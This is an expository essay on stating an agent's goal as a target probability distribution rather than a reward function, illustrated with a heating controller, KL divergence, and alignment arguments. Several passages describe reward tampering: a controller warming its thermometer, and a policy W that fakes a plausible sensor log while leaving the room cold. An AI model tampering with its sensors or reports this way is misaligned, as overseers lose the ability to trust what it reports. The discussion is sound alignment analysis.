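# Specifying an agent's goal as a target distribution instead of a reward function

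## What it means to state a goal as a probability distribution

A designer can state an artificial agent's goal as a probability distribution, which specifies how often each possible outcome should occur, and then look for behaviour that makes the outcomes occur about that often. Engineers more commonly write a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and build the agent to maximise the total. Sajid and colleagues, in *Active inference* (2019), contrast agents that try to be in states of high value with agents that try to be in states whose outcomes match a target distribution. They concede that this is partly a false distinction, since one can read a reward as the logarithm of a probability, but they hold that matching a distribution still differs from maximising a reward.

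The distribution that states the goal is called the target distribution, written τ (tau). Control engineers who practise fully probabilistic design call it the ideal distribution. Researchers in active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, call it the preference distribution.

### A heating controller

Suppose a controller heats one room. Each day the room is cold, comfortable or hot, and the household writes its goal as τ = (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), which means one cold day, eighteen comfortable days and one hot day out of twenty.

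The controller's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which here are boiler settings. A policy can be fixed (if the forecast is below 5 °C, run the boiler on high) or random (if the forecast is below 5 °C, run it on high with probability 0.9 and on low with probability 0.1). In *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, Garrabé and Russo (2022) cover both cases by writing a policy as a probability for each action given the current state. A fixed rule gives one action probability 1.

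A policy alone does not settle how warm the room gets. The weather and the walls have a part in it too, and the same rule in a draughty house would leave more cold days. The actual distribution, written p, is what the policy and its surroundings produce together. Write $x_k$ for the state of the room on day $k$, $u_k$ for the boiler setting and $\pi$ for the policy. Over $T$ days, if each day depends only on the day before and the current setting, the actual distribution factors as

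$$p(x_{0:T},u_{1:T}) = p(x_0)\prod_{k=1}^{T} p(x_k\mid x_{k-1},u_k)\,\pi(u_k\mid x_{k-1}).$$

The builder chooses only $\pi$. The other factors describe how the room started and how it responds to the boiler, so a target can be unreachable. For example, no boiler setting will cool a room in a heatwave. *Fully probabilistic control design* (Kárný and Guy, 2006) sets the target for the starting state $x_0$ equal to its actual distribution, because no control strategy can influence it.

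For the heating example, we only need to track the share of days with each outcome. Policy A produces (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and policy B produces (0.01, 0.98, 0.01).

A reward function for this room might give 1 for a comfortable day and 0 for any other. Policy A then earns 0.90 a day on average and policy B earns 0.98. Zugarová and Guy (2020), in *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies*, define reward more generally, as a number the agent receives at each step, which can depend on the previous state, the action and the next state. The reward hypothesis is the assumption that any decision problem can be expressed with some reward, and Garrabé and Russo treat its validity as a matter of debate. Zugarová and Guy replace the reward with an ideal distribution over states and actions.

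Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −ln p(x) under p, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A room that is comfortable every day has entropy 0. Policy A's outcomes have an entropy of 0.394 nats, and policy B's have 0.112. A room that is cold, comfortable and hot equally often would have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.099 nats, which is the maximum for three outcomes.

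A real controller has to infer comfort from a thermometer and perhaps a humidity sensor. Comfort is then a latent variable, a quantity in the agent's model that the agent does not observe directly. For simplicity, the example assumes that someone keeps a correct record of cold, comfortable and hot days.

### Comparing the actual distribution with the target

The usual measure of how far p lies from τ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

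$$D(p\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{\tau(x)}.$$

The divergence D(p‖τ) is the average of the logarithm of each outcome's actual probability divided by its target probability, weighted by the actual probability. Kárný and Guy state that it is never negative, and that it is zero only when the two distributions are the same (apart from differences on sets of outcomes that have probability zero). The objective is to choose the policy that minimises it. For policy A, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. For policy B, the sum is as follows.

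| Outcome | B | τ | B/τ | ln(B/τ) | B × ln(B/τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.200 | −1.609 | −0.0161 |
| Comfortable | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.089 | 0.0852 | 0.0835 |
| Hot | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.200 | −1.609 | −0.0161 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.0513 |

So D(B‖τ) = 0.051 nats. Single rows can be negative, as two of these are, but the total cannot.

B's divergence of 0.051 nats puts it fairly close to the target. A controller that left the room hot every day would have a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. The divergence also measures how quickly an inspector could tell B from τ using only B's daily log. If the days are independent, each one adds an average of 0.051 nats to the log odds that the log came from B rather than τ. Starting from even odds, the inspector would need about two months of data to reach 20 to 1.

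Policy A is better by the divergence, and policy B is better by the simple reward, with eight more comfortable days in every hundred. A controller that always kept the room comfortable would have a divergence of ln(1/0.90), or 0.105 nats, about twice that of B. Many readers will find this absurd. Whether it is depends on what the household meant by the three numbers in τ, which are compatible with two different wishes. If the household wrote 0.05 as the share of bad days it could tolerate, B is the better controller and τ states its wish poorly. If someone in the house really wants the occasional cold night and the occasional hot one, A is better.

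### What the specifier has to decide

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) point out in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* that one can trivially describe any system in a steady state as minimizing KL divergence by taking its actual distribution as the target. For example, a broken heater that leaves a room cold all winter perfectly matches a target of permanent cold. A low divergence therefore doesn't show that an agent is doing well unless someone has justified the choice of target, τ.

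In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) report that how to specify the preference distribution has received "hardly any attention" in active inference. They gave four agents the same navigation task in a small grid world, each with a different preference distribution. The distributions varied in how strongly they favoured the goal and in whether they included intermediate goals. Intermediate goals gave the best performance overall, but the agents that had them learned less about how their actions changed the world. One grid world is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that two targets with the same final destination can produce agents that perform and learn differently.

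The person who specifies a target faces five decisions, and they come in a natural order, because each one depends on those before it.

1. Which variables the target covers. For the heater these could be thermometer readings, the true temperature of the room, or the comfort of the people in it.
2. What shape it has: how much probability each outcome gets, whether any outcome gets none, and whether there is one peak or several. Kárný and Guy recommend targets with several peaks where a controller has to serve several objectives.
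3. Which divergence to minimise. D(p‖τ) averages over what the agent does, and swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL, which penalises different mistakes.
4. How to compute the policy. With three outcomes and a handful of boiler settings one can try every option, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of days.
5. How to check the result. Somebody has to ask whether τ expresses what the household wanted, and also whether the log of real days agrees with the p that the builder calculated from a model.

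### Where the idea came from

Several fields arrived at this formulation, for different reasons. In control engineering, Kárný (1996), in *Towards Fully Probabilistic Control Design*, wanted to reduce computation. Minimising an expected loss was attractive in theory but took too much computing, and minimising the KL divergence between actual and desired behaviour led to simpler equations. Computing was also the motive in KL control, which Hafner and colleagues trace to Emanuel Todorov and to Bert Kappen and his co-workers. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, used the divergence to penalise the agent for departing from the way the system would behave without control. In his smallest example the agent can bias a fair coin, with a penalty of 1 for heads and none for tails. The best bias still leaves heads a probability of 0.27, because a stronger bias would add more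 to the divergence penalty than it took off the expected penalty for heads. The neuroscientists Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, were working on a theory of the brain. They specified good behaviour by "the probability distribution of desired states" and solved a standard control problem, in which a car has to get up a hill, without any notion of reward. In 2020 Hafner and colleagues set out a common framework, with an actual distribution, a target and latent variables, in a conceptual paper with no experiments. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, took up the subject at about the same time. John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021) in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, argued that one can describe any agent that maximises expected utility as trying to make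 the world look like a particular probabilistic model. Beren Millidge's short post *Don't argmax distribution match* (2022) proposed matching a distribution as a safer objective than maximising a reward.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

Reward functions are hard to write. The household knows roughly how often it wants the room to be comfortable, but it probably doesn't know whether a hot day is as bad as a cold one or twice as bad, or how many cold days would outweigh a month of high gas bills. A reward function implies an answer to every such question, including those its writer never considered, and some of the answers will be wrong.

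Small errors of this kind matter more when an agent maximises its reward, because it looks for the outcome with the highest score, and a mistake in the reward can easily create that outcome. For example, if the reward is 1 for each day on which the thermometer reads between 19 and 22 °C, a sufficiently capable controller could earn it by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises for it. Millidge considers reward maximisation exceptionally bad for alignment. He argues that when a reward is imperfect, noisy or learned from data, its exact optimum is likely to be a freak case or even adversarial, meaning that it scores well because of the error.

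Wentworth's interest was more theoretical. A utility function on its own is little more than an ordering of outcomes, and he hoped that a model of the world which the agent tries to bring about would give it more meaning. This also has a practical benefit, because someone reviewing a goal can read a statement such as "comfortable on nine days in ten", dispute it and compare it with a log, which is harder to do with a bare score.

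Millidge proposes turning the reward into a distribution and having the agent match it. Many acceptable outcomes then keep some probability, so the agent has less reason to pursue the single best one. Millidge gives reasons for this in the post but no experiments. Changing the objective also doesn't fix a badly chosen variable. For example, if the target distribution τ is over thermometer readings, a controller can match it perfectly by warming the thermometer on the right number of days.

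## What a target distribution says that a reward function does not

One line of algebra is enough to convert a target distribution into a reward function, or a reward function into a target distribution. The two express the same goal as long as the agent maximises an expected total. If the agent tries to match the target instead, its goal is different, and for the heating controller this leads to a different policy.

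### Converting in both directions

Taking the logarithm of a target distribution gives a reward function, r(x) = ln τ(x). Under the household's target of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), a comfortable day has a reward of ln 0.90, or −0.105, and a cold or hot day has a reward of ln 0.05, or −2.996. All the rewards are negative, but only the difference of 2.890 between them affects what the agent does. An outcome with a target probability of zero has a reward of minus infinity, so the agent rejects any policy that has any chance of producing it.

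The other direction starts from a utility u, which gives a number to each of a finite set of outcomes. Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number α, leaves every choice of a utility maximiser unchanged. Wentworth uses this freedom to turn u into probabilities:

$$\tau_\alpha(x)=\frac{\exp(\alpha u(x))}{\sum_y \exp(\alpha u(y))}.$$

This is a valid distribution for every α > 0, so one utility function yields a family of targets, called Boltzmann targets, with temperature 1/α. Suppose the reward is 1 for a comfortable day and 0 for any other. As before, policy A keeps the room comfortable on 90% of days and policy B on 98%.

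| α | Comfortable share in the target | D(A‖τ) | D(B‖τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.257 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| 2.89 (ln 18) | 0.900 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.119 | 0.001 |

The third row is the household's own target. An agent that maximises the expected value of ln τ picks B in every row, because changing α only rescales its reward and shifts it by a constant. An agent that matches the target picks A in the first three rows and B in the last. The reward does not determine α, so anyone who converts a reward into a target for matching must also decide how often the less good outcomes should happen.

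### Utility as description length

Wentworth's claim that a utility maximiser tries to make the world look like a model comes from coding theory. An efficient code gives shorter strings to more common outcomes. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The best code for a distribution τ uses −log₂ τ(x) bits for outcome x. If the outcomes are instead drawn from a distribution p, the average length is −Σ p(x) log₂ τ(x).

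Wentworth deliberately builds the code for the world as the designer wants it to be, although using a code built for the wrong distribution is normally a mistake. In his example of a building site, the code is for a world that probably contains a house. A pile of lumber takes many bits to describe in this code and a finished house takes few, so building the house shortens the description.

In a code for the household's target, a comfortable day takes 0.15 bits and a cold or hot day takes 4.32. Fractions of a bit are possible because the code encodes many days together. Recording a thousand days takes about 569 bits under policy A and about 235 under policy B. The average length per day is the expected value of −ln τ, converted from nats to bits, so the policy with the shortest log also has the highest expected utility.

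The average length splits into two parts, written here in nats:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln\tau(x)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,\tau).$$

H(p) is the entropy of the outcomes. The actual distribution comes first inside the divergence, although Wentworth's post prints the two distributions in reverse order, as a later reviewer noticed. Policy A's total of 0.394 is all entropy, since its divergence is 0. Policy B's total of 0.163 is 0.112 of entropy plus 0.051 of divergence. B matches the target less well than A but has the lower total because its outcomes are more predictable. Maximising utility therefore pushes towards predictability as well as towards the target.

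Wentworth wanted to interpret the whole objective as matching a target, so he needed the entropy to stay constant. In some physical settings, no policy can reduce it. For other cases, he added variables to the description. Suppose an agent can choose whether a coin or a die determines a result. In the enlarged description, the coin flip and the die roll both always happen, and the agent chooses only which one to copy, so the total entropy is the same for either choice. The enlarged target is uniform over the added variables, so none of their values is preferred.

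The same construction works for the heater. Suppose that each day there are two independent draws, one from policy A's outcomes and one from policy B's, and the controller picks which one becomes the real state of the room. The full record then has an entropy of 0.506 nats under either choice. Its divergence from the enlarged target is 2.085 nats for A and 1.854 for B, so B is closer by 0.231 nats, the same as its margin under the reward.

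However, policy A, which matched the household's target exactly, is now more than two nats away from the enlarged one. No policy can bring the new divergence to zero, because the room always copies one of the draws and the enlarged target treats the room and the draws as unrelated. The equivalence holds for the enlarged target, which covers a different set of variables, so an agent that matches the room's own record will not necessarily behave like a reward maximiser.

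A reader raised another problem in the comments. Many familiar utility functions, such as one that counts paperclips, have no upper limit, but no description can be shorter than zero bits. An agent that minimises bits must therefore have a best possible world, which a paperclip maximiser lacks. The problem cannot arise in Wentworth's conversion as stated, because it assumes a finite set of outcomes. For infinite sets, he replied that utilities with no lower limit are harmless, since their exponentials only approach zero. When utility has no upper limit, the exponentials add up to infinity, so dividing by their sum cannot give probabilities.

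His answer was to leave the distribution unnormalised, making it what statisticians call an improper distribution. If we count paperclips only up to a limit n, the description length of a world with X paperclips is a term that depends only on n, minus αX. As n grows, the first term grows without bound, but it is the same for every world, so we can drop it and still compare the worlds' description lengths using −αX.

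Allowing an improper target, whose weights add up to infinity, preserves the ranking by expected utility, but no actual distribution can match such a target. The agent could always improve its score by making more paperclips. Capping the utility doesn't solve this. If every number of paperclips has utility 1, the exponentials of the utilities still add up to infinity, because there are infinitely many equal terms. A designer who wants matching has to limit the outcomes to a finite set or choose a utility that falls without limit, fast enough for the exponentials to have a finite sum.

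### Two objectives from one target

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, name the two ways of using a target. The evidence objective is to maximise the expected value of ln τ, which is ordinary reward maximisation. The divergence objective is to minimise D(p‖τ). Rearranging the equation above shows that the divergence objective is the evidence objective plus a bonus for the entropy of outcomes. The bonus rewards variety in what happens to the room, which is a different thing from randomness in the boiler settings. (Their paper prints the conversion from reward to target as exp(−r), which would make the best-rewarded outcome the rarest. The accompanying text describes exp(r).)

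The table compares four controllers under the household's target. Policy C, which is new, leaves the room cold on 10% of days and hot on another 10%.

| Policy | Comfortable days | Expected ln τ | Entropy | D(p‖τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comfortable | 100% | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| B | 98% | −0.163 | 0.112 | 0.051 |
| A | 90% | −0.394 | 0.394 | 0 |
| C | 80% | −0.683 | 0.639 | 0.044 |

The evidence objective ranks the controllers in the table's order, from most comfortable to least. The divergence objective ranks A first, then C, then B, and the controller that never fails last.

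Millidge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small simulation. Their target has two peaks, made from bell curves centred on 1 and 4, and the computer adjusts the means and variances of two other bell curves to optimize each objective. The evidence objective collapses the adjustable curves into a very sharp spike at the target's highest point, while the divergence objective makes them reproduce the target almost exactly. The simulation demonstrates the mathematics but gives no evidence about how well real agents can match a target, because it has no environment to interfere and the adjustable curves can take the target's exact shape. The two objectives agree when the target is a single narrow peak.

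An agent with a divergence objective brings about a moderately preferred outcome some of the time, in proportion to how much it prefers that outcome, while an agent with an evidence objective puts all its effort into the most preferred one (Millidge, 2021, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, doctoral thesis).

### Mixtures and the independence axiom

If an agent tosses a weighted coin to choose between two policies, its expected reward can never be higher than that of the better policy. Expected reward is linear in the outcome distribution p, so the mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of theirs. KL divergence from a target distribution is strictly convex in p. Whenever the two policies produce different outcome distributions, the mixture's divergence is lower than the weighted average of theirs, and it can be lower than both.

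Suppose the boiler also serves a second flat, and on the coldest nights it can heat only one of them. The owners want each flat to get the heat with probability ½. Always heating the same flat has a divergence from this target of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while choosing by a fair coin toss has a divergence of 0. No pair of rewards reproduces this ranking. If the rewards for heating the two flats differ, the best policy is to heat the flat with the higher reward every time. If they are equal, the coin toss is optimal, but so is always heating the same flat.

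This conflicts with independence, a standard principle of rational choice. If you like lottery X at least as much as lottery Y, you should like a coin toss between X and any third lottery Z at least as much as a coin toss between Y and Z, and vice versa. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference between lotteries amounts to maximising some expected utility exactly when it satisfies four axioms, one of which is independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies this theorem to agents that maximise reward.

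Let X be heat for upstairs, Y heat for downstairs, and Z heat for upstairs again. By the divergence, X and Y are equally good. Mixing X with Z still heats upstairs every time, with a divergence of 0.693 nats, while mixing Y with Z gives a fair toss between the floors, with a divergence of 0, so the indifference becomes a strict preference. The other three axioms still hold, at least when the target gives every outcome some probability, because the divergence assigns each lottery a number that changes smoothly with the lottery's probabilities.

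A defender of independence would say that the coin cannot matter, because after it lands one flat is warm and the other is cold, just as under a fixed rule. The tenants might reply that a fair draw, unlike a fixed rule, treats them as equals. Counting "cold after a fair draw" and "cold as usual" as different outcomes satisfies both sides. But the reward then depends on how the agent chose, and a log of temperatures is no longer enough to compute it.

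The violation also causes a practical problem. If the agent tosses the coin, gets upstairs and then plans afresh, it faces a guaranteed outcome at 0.693 nats, so it would rather toss again. To prevent this, the designer has to make the agent keep to its original policy.

Independence also fails for some goals unrelated to fairness. Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained problems, in which an agent maximises one expected reward while keeping another above a limit. For example, suppose a landlord wants the cheapest heating that keeps a flat comfortable on at least 90% of days. The landlord prefers an expensive policy that reaches 90% to a cheap one that reaches 80%. If each is mixed equally with the same policy that reaches 100%, the mixtures reach 95% and 90%. Both are acceptable, so the landlord now prefers the cheaper mixture, which contains the cheap policy.

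### What a reward with memory can express

Much of the research on the limits of reward concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. Another is to take different actions in two states. Two policies do this, and any Markov reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states. The paper also reports an experiment with random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets.

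Their proofs cover only deterministic policies. They mention tasks defined by a target distribution as a more general kind, but leave these for later work. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also covers random policies. It proves that under any Markov reward, each state has a set of acceptable actions, and a policy is optimal if and only if it chooses only from those sets, with any probabilities. So no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

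Memory solves the first kind of problem but not the second. An agent that remembers its first move can earn a reward for repeating it. Bowling and colleagues show that any preferences satisfying the four axioms can be expressed by a reward equal to the change in utility at each step, which may depend on the whole history. They need a fifth axiom, about how the agent values delay, to get a Markov reward. But even when the reward depends on the past, expected utility is still linear in the distribution over histories, so any fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that never randomises.

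Whether a reward is enough for the two flats depends on what the owners meant by a half. If they want each flat to get the heat on half of the cold nights, a reward can score that from the log of a single winter. The agent would follow a rota, because over ten nights a rota always gives a split of five and five, whereas nightly coin tosses do so in only about a quarter of winters. If the owners want each night to be an even chance that nobody can predict, a reward on the log won't ensure that.

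A designer can still make a reward maximiser match the target distribution by letting the reward change with the policy. The slope of the divergence gives each outcome a reward of ln τ(x) − ln p(x). While the controller follows policy B, a cold day has a reward of ln(0.05/0.01), or +1.609, and a comfortable day has a reward of −0.085, so the controller gains by adding cold days. When it reaches policy A, every outcome has a reward of 0, so it gains nothing by changing. If the designer froze the rewards at that point, every policy would be optimal. Because the changing reward depends on the agent's current behaviour, the designer can't write it down beforehand as a fixed score for each outcome.

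### The cost of matching

The main argument against the divergence objective is that it penalises an agent for doing better than its target. In a 180-day heating season with a target of 18 uncomfortable days, policy A meets the target, B leaves the room uncomfortable on about 4 days, and C does so on 36. The objective ranks C above B. If new insulation made B possible, a controller following A would reject B, and one already running B would add about 14 uncomfortable days a season to return to the target.

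Millidge and colleagues regard some of this behaviour as reasonable because people do something similar, which psychologists call probability matching. If one option wins 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the second about 10% of the time. They then win 82% of trials, when they could win 90% by always choosing the first. Millidge and colleagues argue that people who do this may be minimising a divergence, which would make the habit less irrational than it looks. They accept that it loses reward in simple, stable tasks, but expect the extra exploration to help when conditions change or there is hidden structure to learn.

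This is a possible explanation, and they call for experiments to test it. The explanation also depends on choosing the right target. The divergence objective produces 90–10 choices only if the target gives the two choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A Boltzmann target built from the two payoff rates does so only at α = 2.75. If the target is a 90% chance of winning, the policy that matches it always picks the better option. In any case, the argument supports matching as a way to learn, but the household already knows it dislikes cold rooms.

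Raising α reduces the penalty, as the first table shows, but also brings the divergence objective closer to ordinary maximisation. The household probably wants ordinary maximisation for comfort, and it would lose nothing by using the evidence objective from the start.

### Changing the units

The divergence objective has one technical advantage when outcomes are continuous. Suppose the household also wants the room to take between one and two hours to warm up on half of mornings, and between two and four hours on the other half. It writes this as a density of 1/(t ln 4), where t runs from 1 to 4 hours. The log density is 1.386 nats higher at one hour than at four, so an agent that maximises it warms the room as fast as possible.

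An engineer who records warm-up speed, s = 1/t, would write the same goal as a density of 1/(s ln 4), where s runs from 0.25 to 1. The log density is now highest at the lowest speed, again by 1.386 nats, so the agent warms the room as slowly as it can. This happens because a density is probability per unit, and converting hours to speed stretches the scale unevenly. Linear changes don't alter which outcome scores highest. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, subtracts the same constant from every score.

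The divergence is the same whether the outcome is measured in hours or in speed, because it depends on the ratio of p to τ, and a change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. With the evidence objective, the problem arises only if the designer derives a new reward from each new density. A designer who prefers that objective can avoid the problem by fixing a score for each outcome once and keeping it when the units change.

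### Which goals need matching

Before choosing an objective, a designer can ask whether anyone would object if the agent produced the best outcome every time without extra expense or effort. For room temperature, the household would presumably welcome that, so a reward expresses the goal better. The same is true of most goals about safety, cost or accuracy, where a designer who specifies a failure rate means it as an upper limit.

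The owners of the two flats would object, because the "best" flat would get all the heat. They then have to decide whether they care about each flat's share over time or its chance of getting heat on each occasion. A reward with memory, or a rota, is enough to give them equal shares over a winter. Matching a target distribution is the right choice when the chances on each occasion are themselves the goal. For example, a family on holiday might want the lights to come on at times that a burglar can't learn, and a council allocating places by lottery wants every applicant to have the same chance. A single system can use a target distribution for who gets the heat and a reward for comfort.

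A designer may also prefer matching as protection against a mistake in the target, which is the reason Millidge gave in his post on argmax. Whether matching helps with that depends on how agents behave when their target is wrong, not on what the household wants.

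## Choosing the variables: sensor readings, world states or latent variables

The household's target could cover thermometer readings, air temperature or people's comfort. Thermometer readings are observations, the data the agent receives. Air temperature is part of the world state, whether or not anything measures it. Comfort is a latent variable, which the agent has to infer. Outside a simulator, the agent has to infer air temperature too, so a target over world states usually becomes a target over latent variables in practice.

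### A thermometer that always looks right

So far the example has assumed that someone keeps a correct record of the days. Suppose instead that the controller has only its thermometer, and that there is a small heating element next to the thermometer. Policy W uses the element to produce readings with the distribution (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and hardly runs the boiler. The room itself is cold on 90% of days, comfortable on 10% and never hot.

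The readings match the target exactly, so their divergence is 0. The divergence for the room itself is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.90), or 2.38 nats. If the target is defined over readings, W scores the same as policy A, which actually heats the room, and W scores better than A if gas costs anything.

Alignment researchers call this reward tampering, which means the agent interferes with the process that produces its score instead of doing the task. The extreme case is a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent write its own observations. Having the agent match a distribution doesn't prevent tampering and may make it harder to detect. A reward maximiser with the same heating element would log a comfortable room every day, which might look suspicious, while W's log contains a believable number of cold and hot days.

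As de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, an advantage of defining goals on observations is that the set of possible observations stays the same however much the agent revises its picture of the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, has a goal of this kind. But de Blanc rejects the approach because builders care about changes in the environment and an agent may try to manipulate any external system that supplies its reward. Another advantage of a target over readings is that it is easy to audit, since anyone can use the log to compute the divergence. Such a target is a reasonable choice when the agent can affect the sensor only by changing the room. For example, a controller with three boiler settings and a sealed thermometer can't carry out policy W.

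### One objective for inputs and latents

Hafner and colleagues put observations and latents into a single objective. They write x for the inputs that reach the agent's sensors and z for the remaining variables, which can include inferred states and actions. The agent minimises

$$D\big(p(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(x,z)-\ln \tau(x,z)\big],$$

where the average is under the actual distribution p. Actions reduce it by changing which inputs arrive. Perception reduces it by changing p(z|x), the agent's belief about the latents given its inputs.

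For the heater, let x be the thermometer reading and z the state of the room. The designer wants the room's states to occur in the household's shares. The designer also wants the thermometer to match the room on 95% of days and to show a random draw from the same shares on the other 5%. This gives the following joint target:

| | Room cold | Room comfortable | Room hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cold | 0.0476 | 0.0023 | 0.0001 |
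| Reading comfortable | 0.0023 | 0.8955 | 0.0023 |
| Reading hot | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.0476 |

There are two ways to split the objective into a preference term and an information term. The first writes p(x,z) as p(x)p(z|x) and τ(x,z) as τ(z)τ(x|z). Substituting these and grouping the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,D\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,\tau(z)\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\tau(x|z)-\ln p(x)\big].$$

The preference term keeps beliefs close to the preferred latents. The information term is large when the latents predict the inputs well and the inputs are varied. The second split writes p(x,z) as p(z)p(x|z) and τ(x,z) as τ(x)τ(z|x):

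$$\mathbb{E}\,D\big(p(x|z)\,\|\,\tau(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\tau(z|x)-\ln p(z)\big].$$

Here the preferences apply to the inputs, and the information term measures how much seeing the inputs would change the agent's beliefs about the latents.

Both information terms are lower bounds on the mutual information I(x;z), which is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other on average. In the second split, the term equals I(x;z) − E D(p(z|x)‖τ(z|x)), so it reaches the mutual information when the target's conditional distribution τ(z|x) equals the actual one, p(z|x). Hafner and colleagues conclude that an expressive target, one that captures how x and z depend on each other, makes the agent seek information.

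That conclusion needs a qualification, because the preference term contains the same mutual information with the opposite sign. It equals I(x;z) + D(p(x)‖τ(x)). When we add the two terms, I(x;z) cancels, which leaves a form that Millidge and colleagues derive:

$$D\big(p(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}\,D\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,\tau(z|x)\big).$$

If policy A runs in a house where the thermometer works as the designer wanted, the preference and information terms are both 0.343 nats and cancel, so the total is 0. The agent seeks only as much dependence between the readings and the room as the target contains, rather than unlimited information.

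This drive can still be strong. Suppose the only thermometer is in the hall, which is cold, comfortable and hot on the right shares of days, but whose temperature is unrelated to the room's. Even if the room matches the household's target shares exactly, the joint divergence is 0.458 nats. If the thermometer instead works as the designer wanted, but the room is uncomfortable on 47% of days, half of them cold and half hot, the divergence is 0.447 nats. A controller that had to choose between these situations would choose the second, which nobody in the household wanted.

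A designer can remove the drive by setting τ(x|z) equal to p(x|z), the actual distribution of sensor readings given the room's state, much as Kárný and Guy do for a system's starting state. The sensor factor then cancels, leaving only the divergence over the room's states, D(p(z)‖τ(z)).

A target over readings alone does not distinguish information from noise. Millidge and colleagues trace information-seeking to the entropy of observations, which a divergence objective rewards. That entropy is the sum of information about the latents and noise. Policy A's readings match the target perfectly, and their 0.39 nats of entropy consist of 0.34 nats of information about the room and 0.05 nats of noise. A broken thermometer that shows random readings in the same proportions also matches the target perfectly, but all 0.39 nats are noise.

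*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) argues that an agent uncertain about the current state cannot reliably bring about the observations it prefers, so it has to gather information first. For example, a controller that can't tell whether a window is open doesn't know which boiler setting will make the room comfortable. An ordinary reward maximiser that plans ahead would also check the window if the answer might change its decision, but an agent with an expressive joint target may check even when the answer won't change what it does.

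### The drive that comes with each latent

Hafner and colleagues list the latents that existing agents use and the behaviour each one adds to the objective. The heater examples are new.

| Latent | How the target treats it | Drive | In the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Independent of inputs | Varied actions | Varies the boiler settings |
| Actions | Linked to inputs | Empowerment, or influence over future inputs | Picks settings whose effects show up in the readings |
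| Skills | Linked to inputs | Discovery of distinct behaviours | Learns heating routines that someone could tell apart from the temperatures |
| States | Linked to inputs | Information about the current situation | Checks whether a window is open |
| Model parameters | Linked to inputs | Information about how the world works | Tries unusual settings to learn how fast the walls lose heat |

The first row is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents. Its target treats actions and inputs as separate factors, so it gives the agent no reason to seek information. A skill is a choice that governs many actions, such as "warm the room slowly before dawn".

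States and parameters also add a term for past inputs, because the agent never observes them directly and has to fit its beliefs about them to old data as well as seek new data. Actions and skills don't add this term, since the agent already knows which ones it chose. Hafner and colleagues recommend including an information-gain term for every latent that the agent must infer, so that it pursues the same objective for past and future inputs.

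A modelling decision can therefore change the goal. An engineer might add wall insulation as a latent variable because it improves the forecasts. If the target covers that variable, the controller gains a reason to run heating experiments at night, and other latents in the target can add more such reasons.

### What experiments have measured

*MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) tests the case in the table's last row. The latent variable is the unknown rules that determine how the environment responds to actions and gives rewards. The agent trains several models of these rules and uses their disagreement to estimate how much it would learn from an action. It then maximises reward plus two bonuses, one for varying its actions and one for the information it expects to gain.

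They added the information bonus to existing algorithms, including soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that already rewards varied actions, and ran each test with five random seeds. SAC with the bonus did best overall on a range of simulated control tasks, though some other methods matched it on individual tasks. On a simulated humanoid robot, it did better than plain SAC overall but was slightly slower to learn to stand, a task that needs little exploration. The most telling test penalized large actions, which can lead an agent to settle on the poor solution of doing nothing. Plain SAC struggled on this test, especially at balancing a pole and walking, and SAC with the bonus did best.

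These results measure task reward, so they show that seeking information helps an agent learn difficult tasks, but not whether the agent matches a target distribution or experiments when its owner would rather it didn't. Replacing information gain with a different exploration bonus also did much better than plain SAC, though not as well as information gain, so some of the benefit comes from directed exploration in general. The method needs more computation because the agent has to train several models. The tested algorithm also tunes the weights of its two bonuses separately, whereas the divergence would make them equal.

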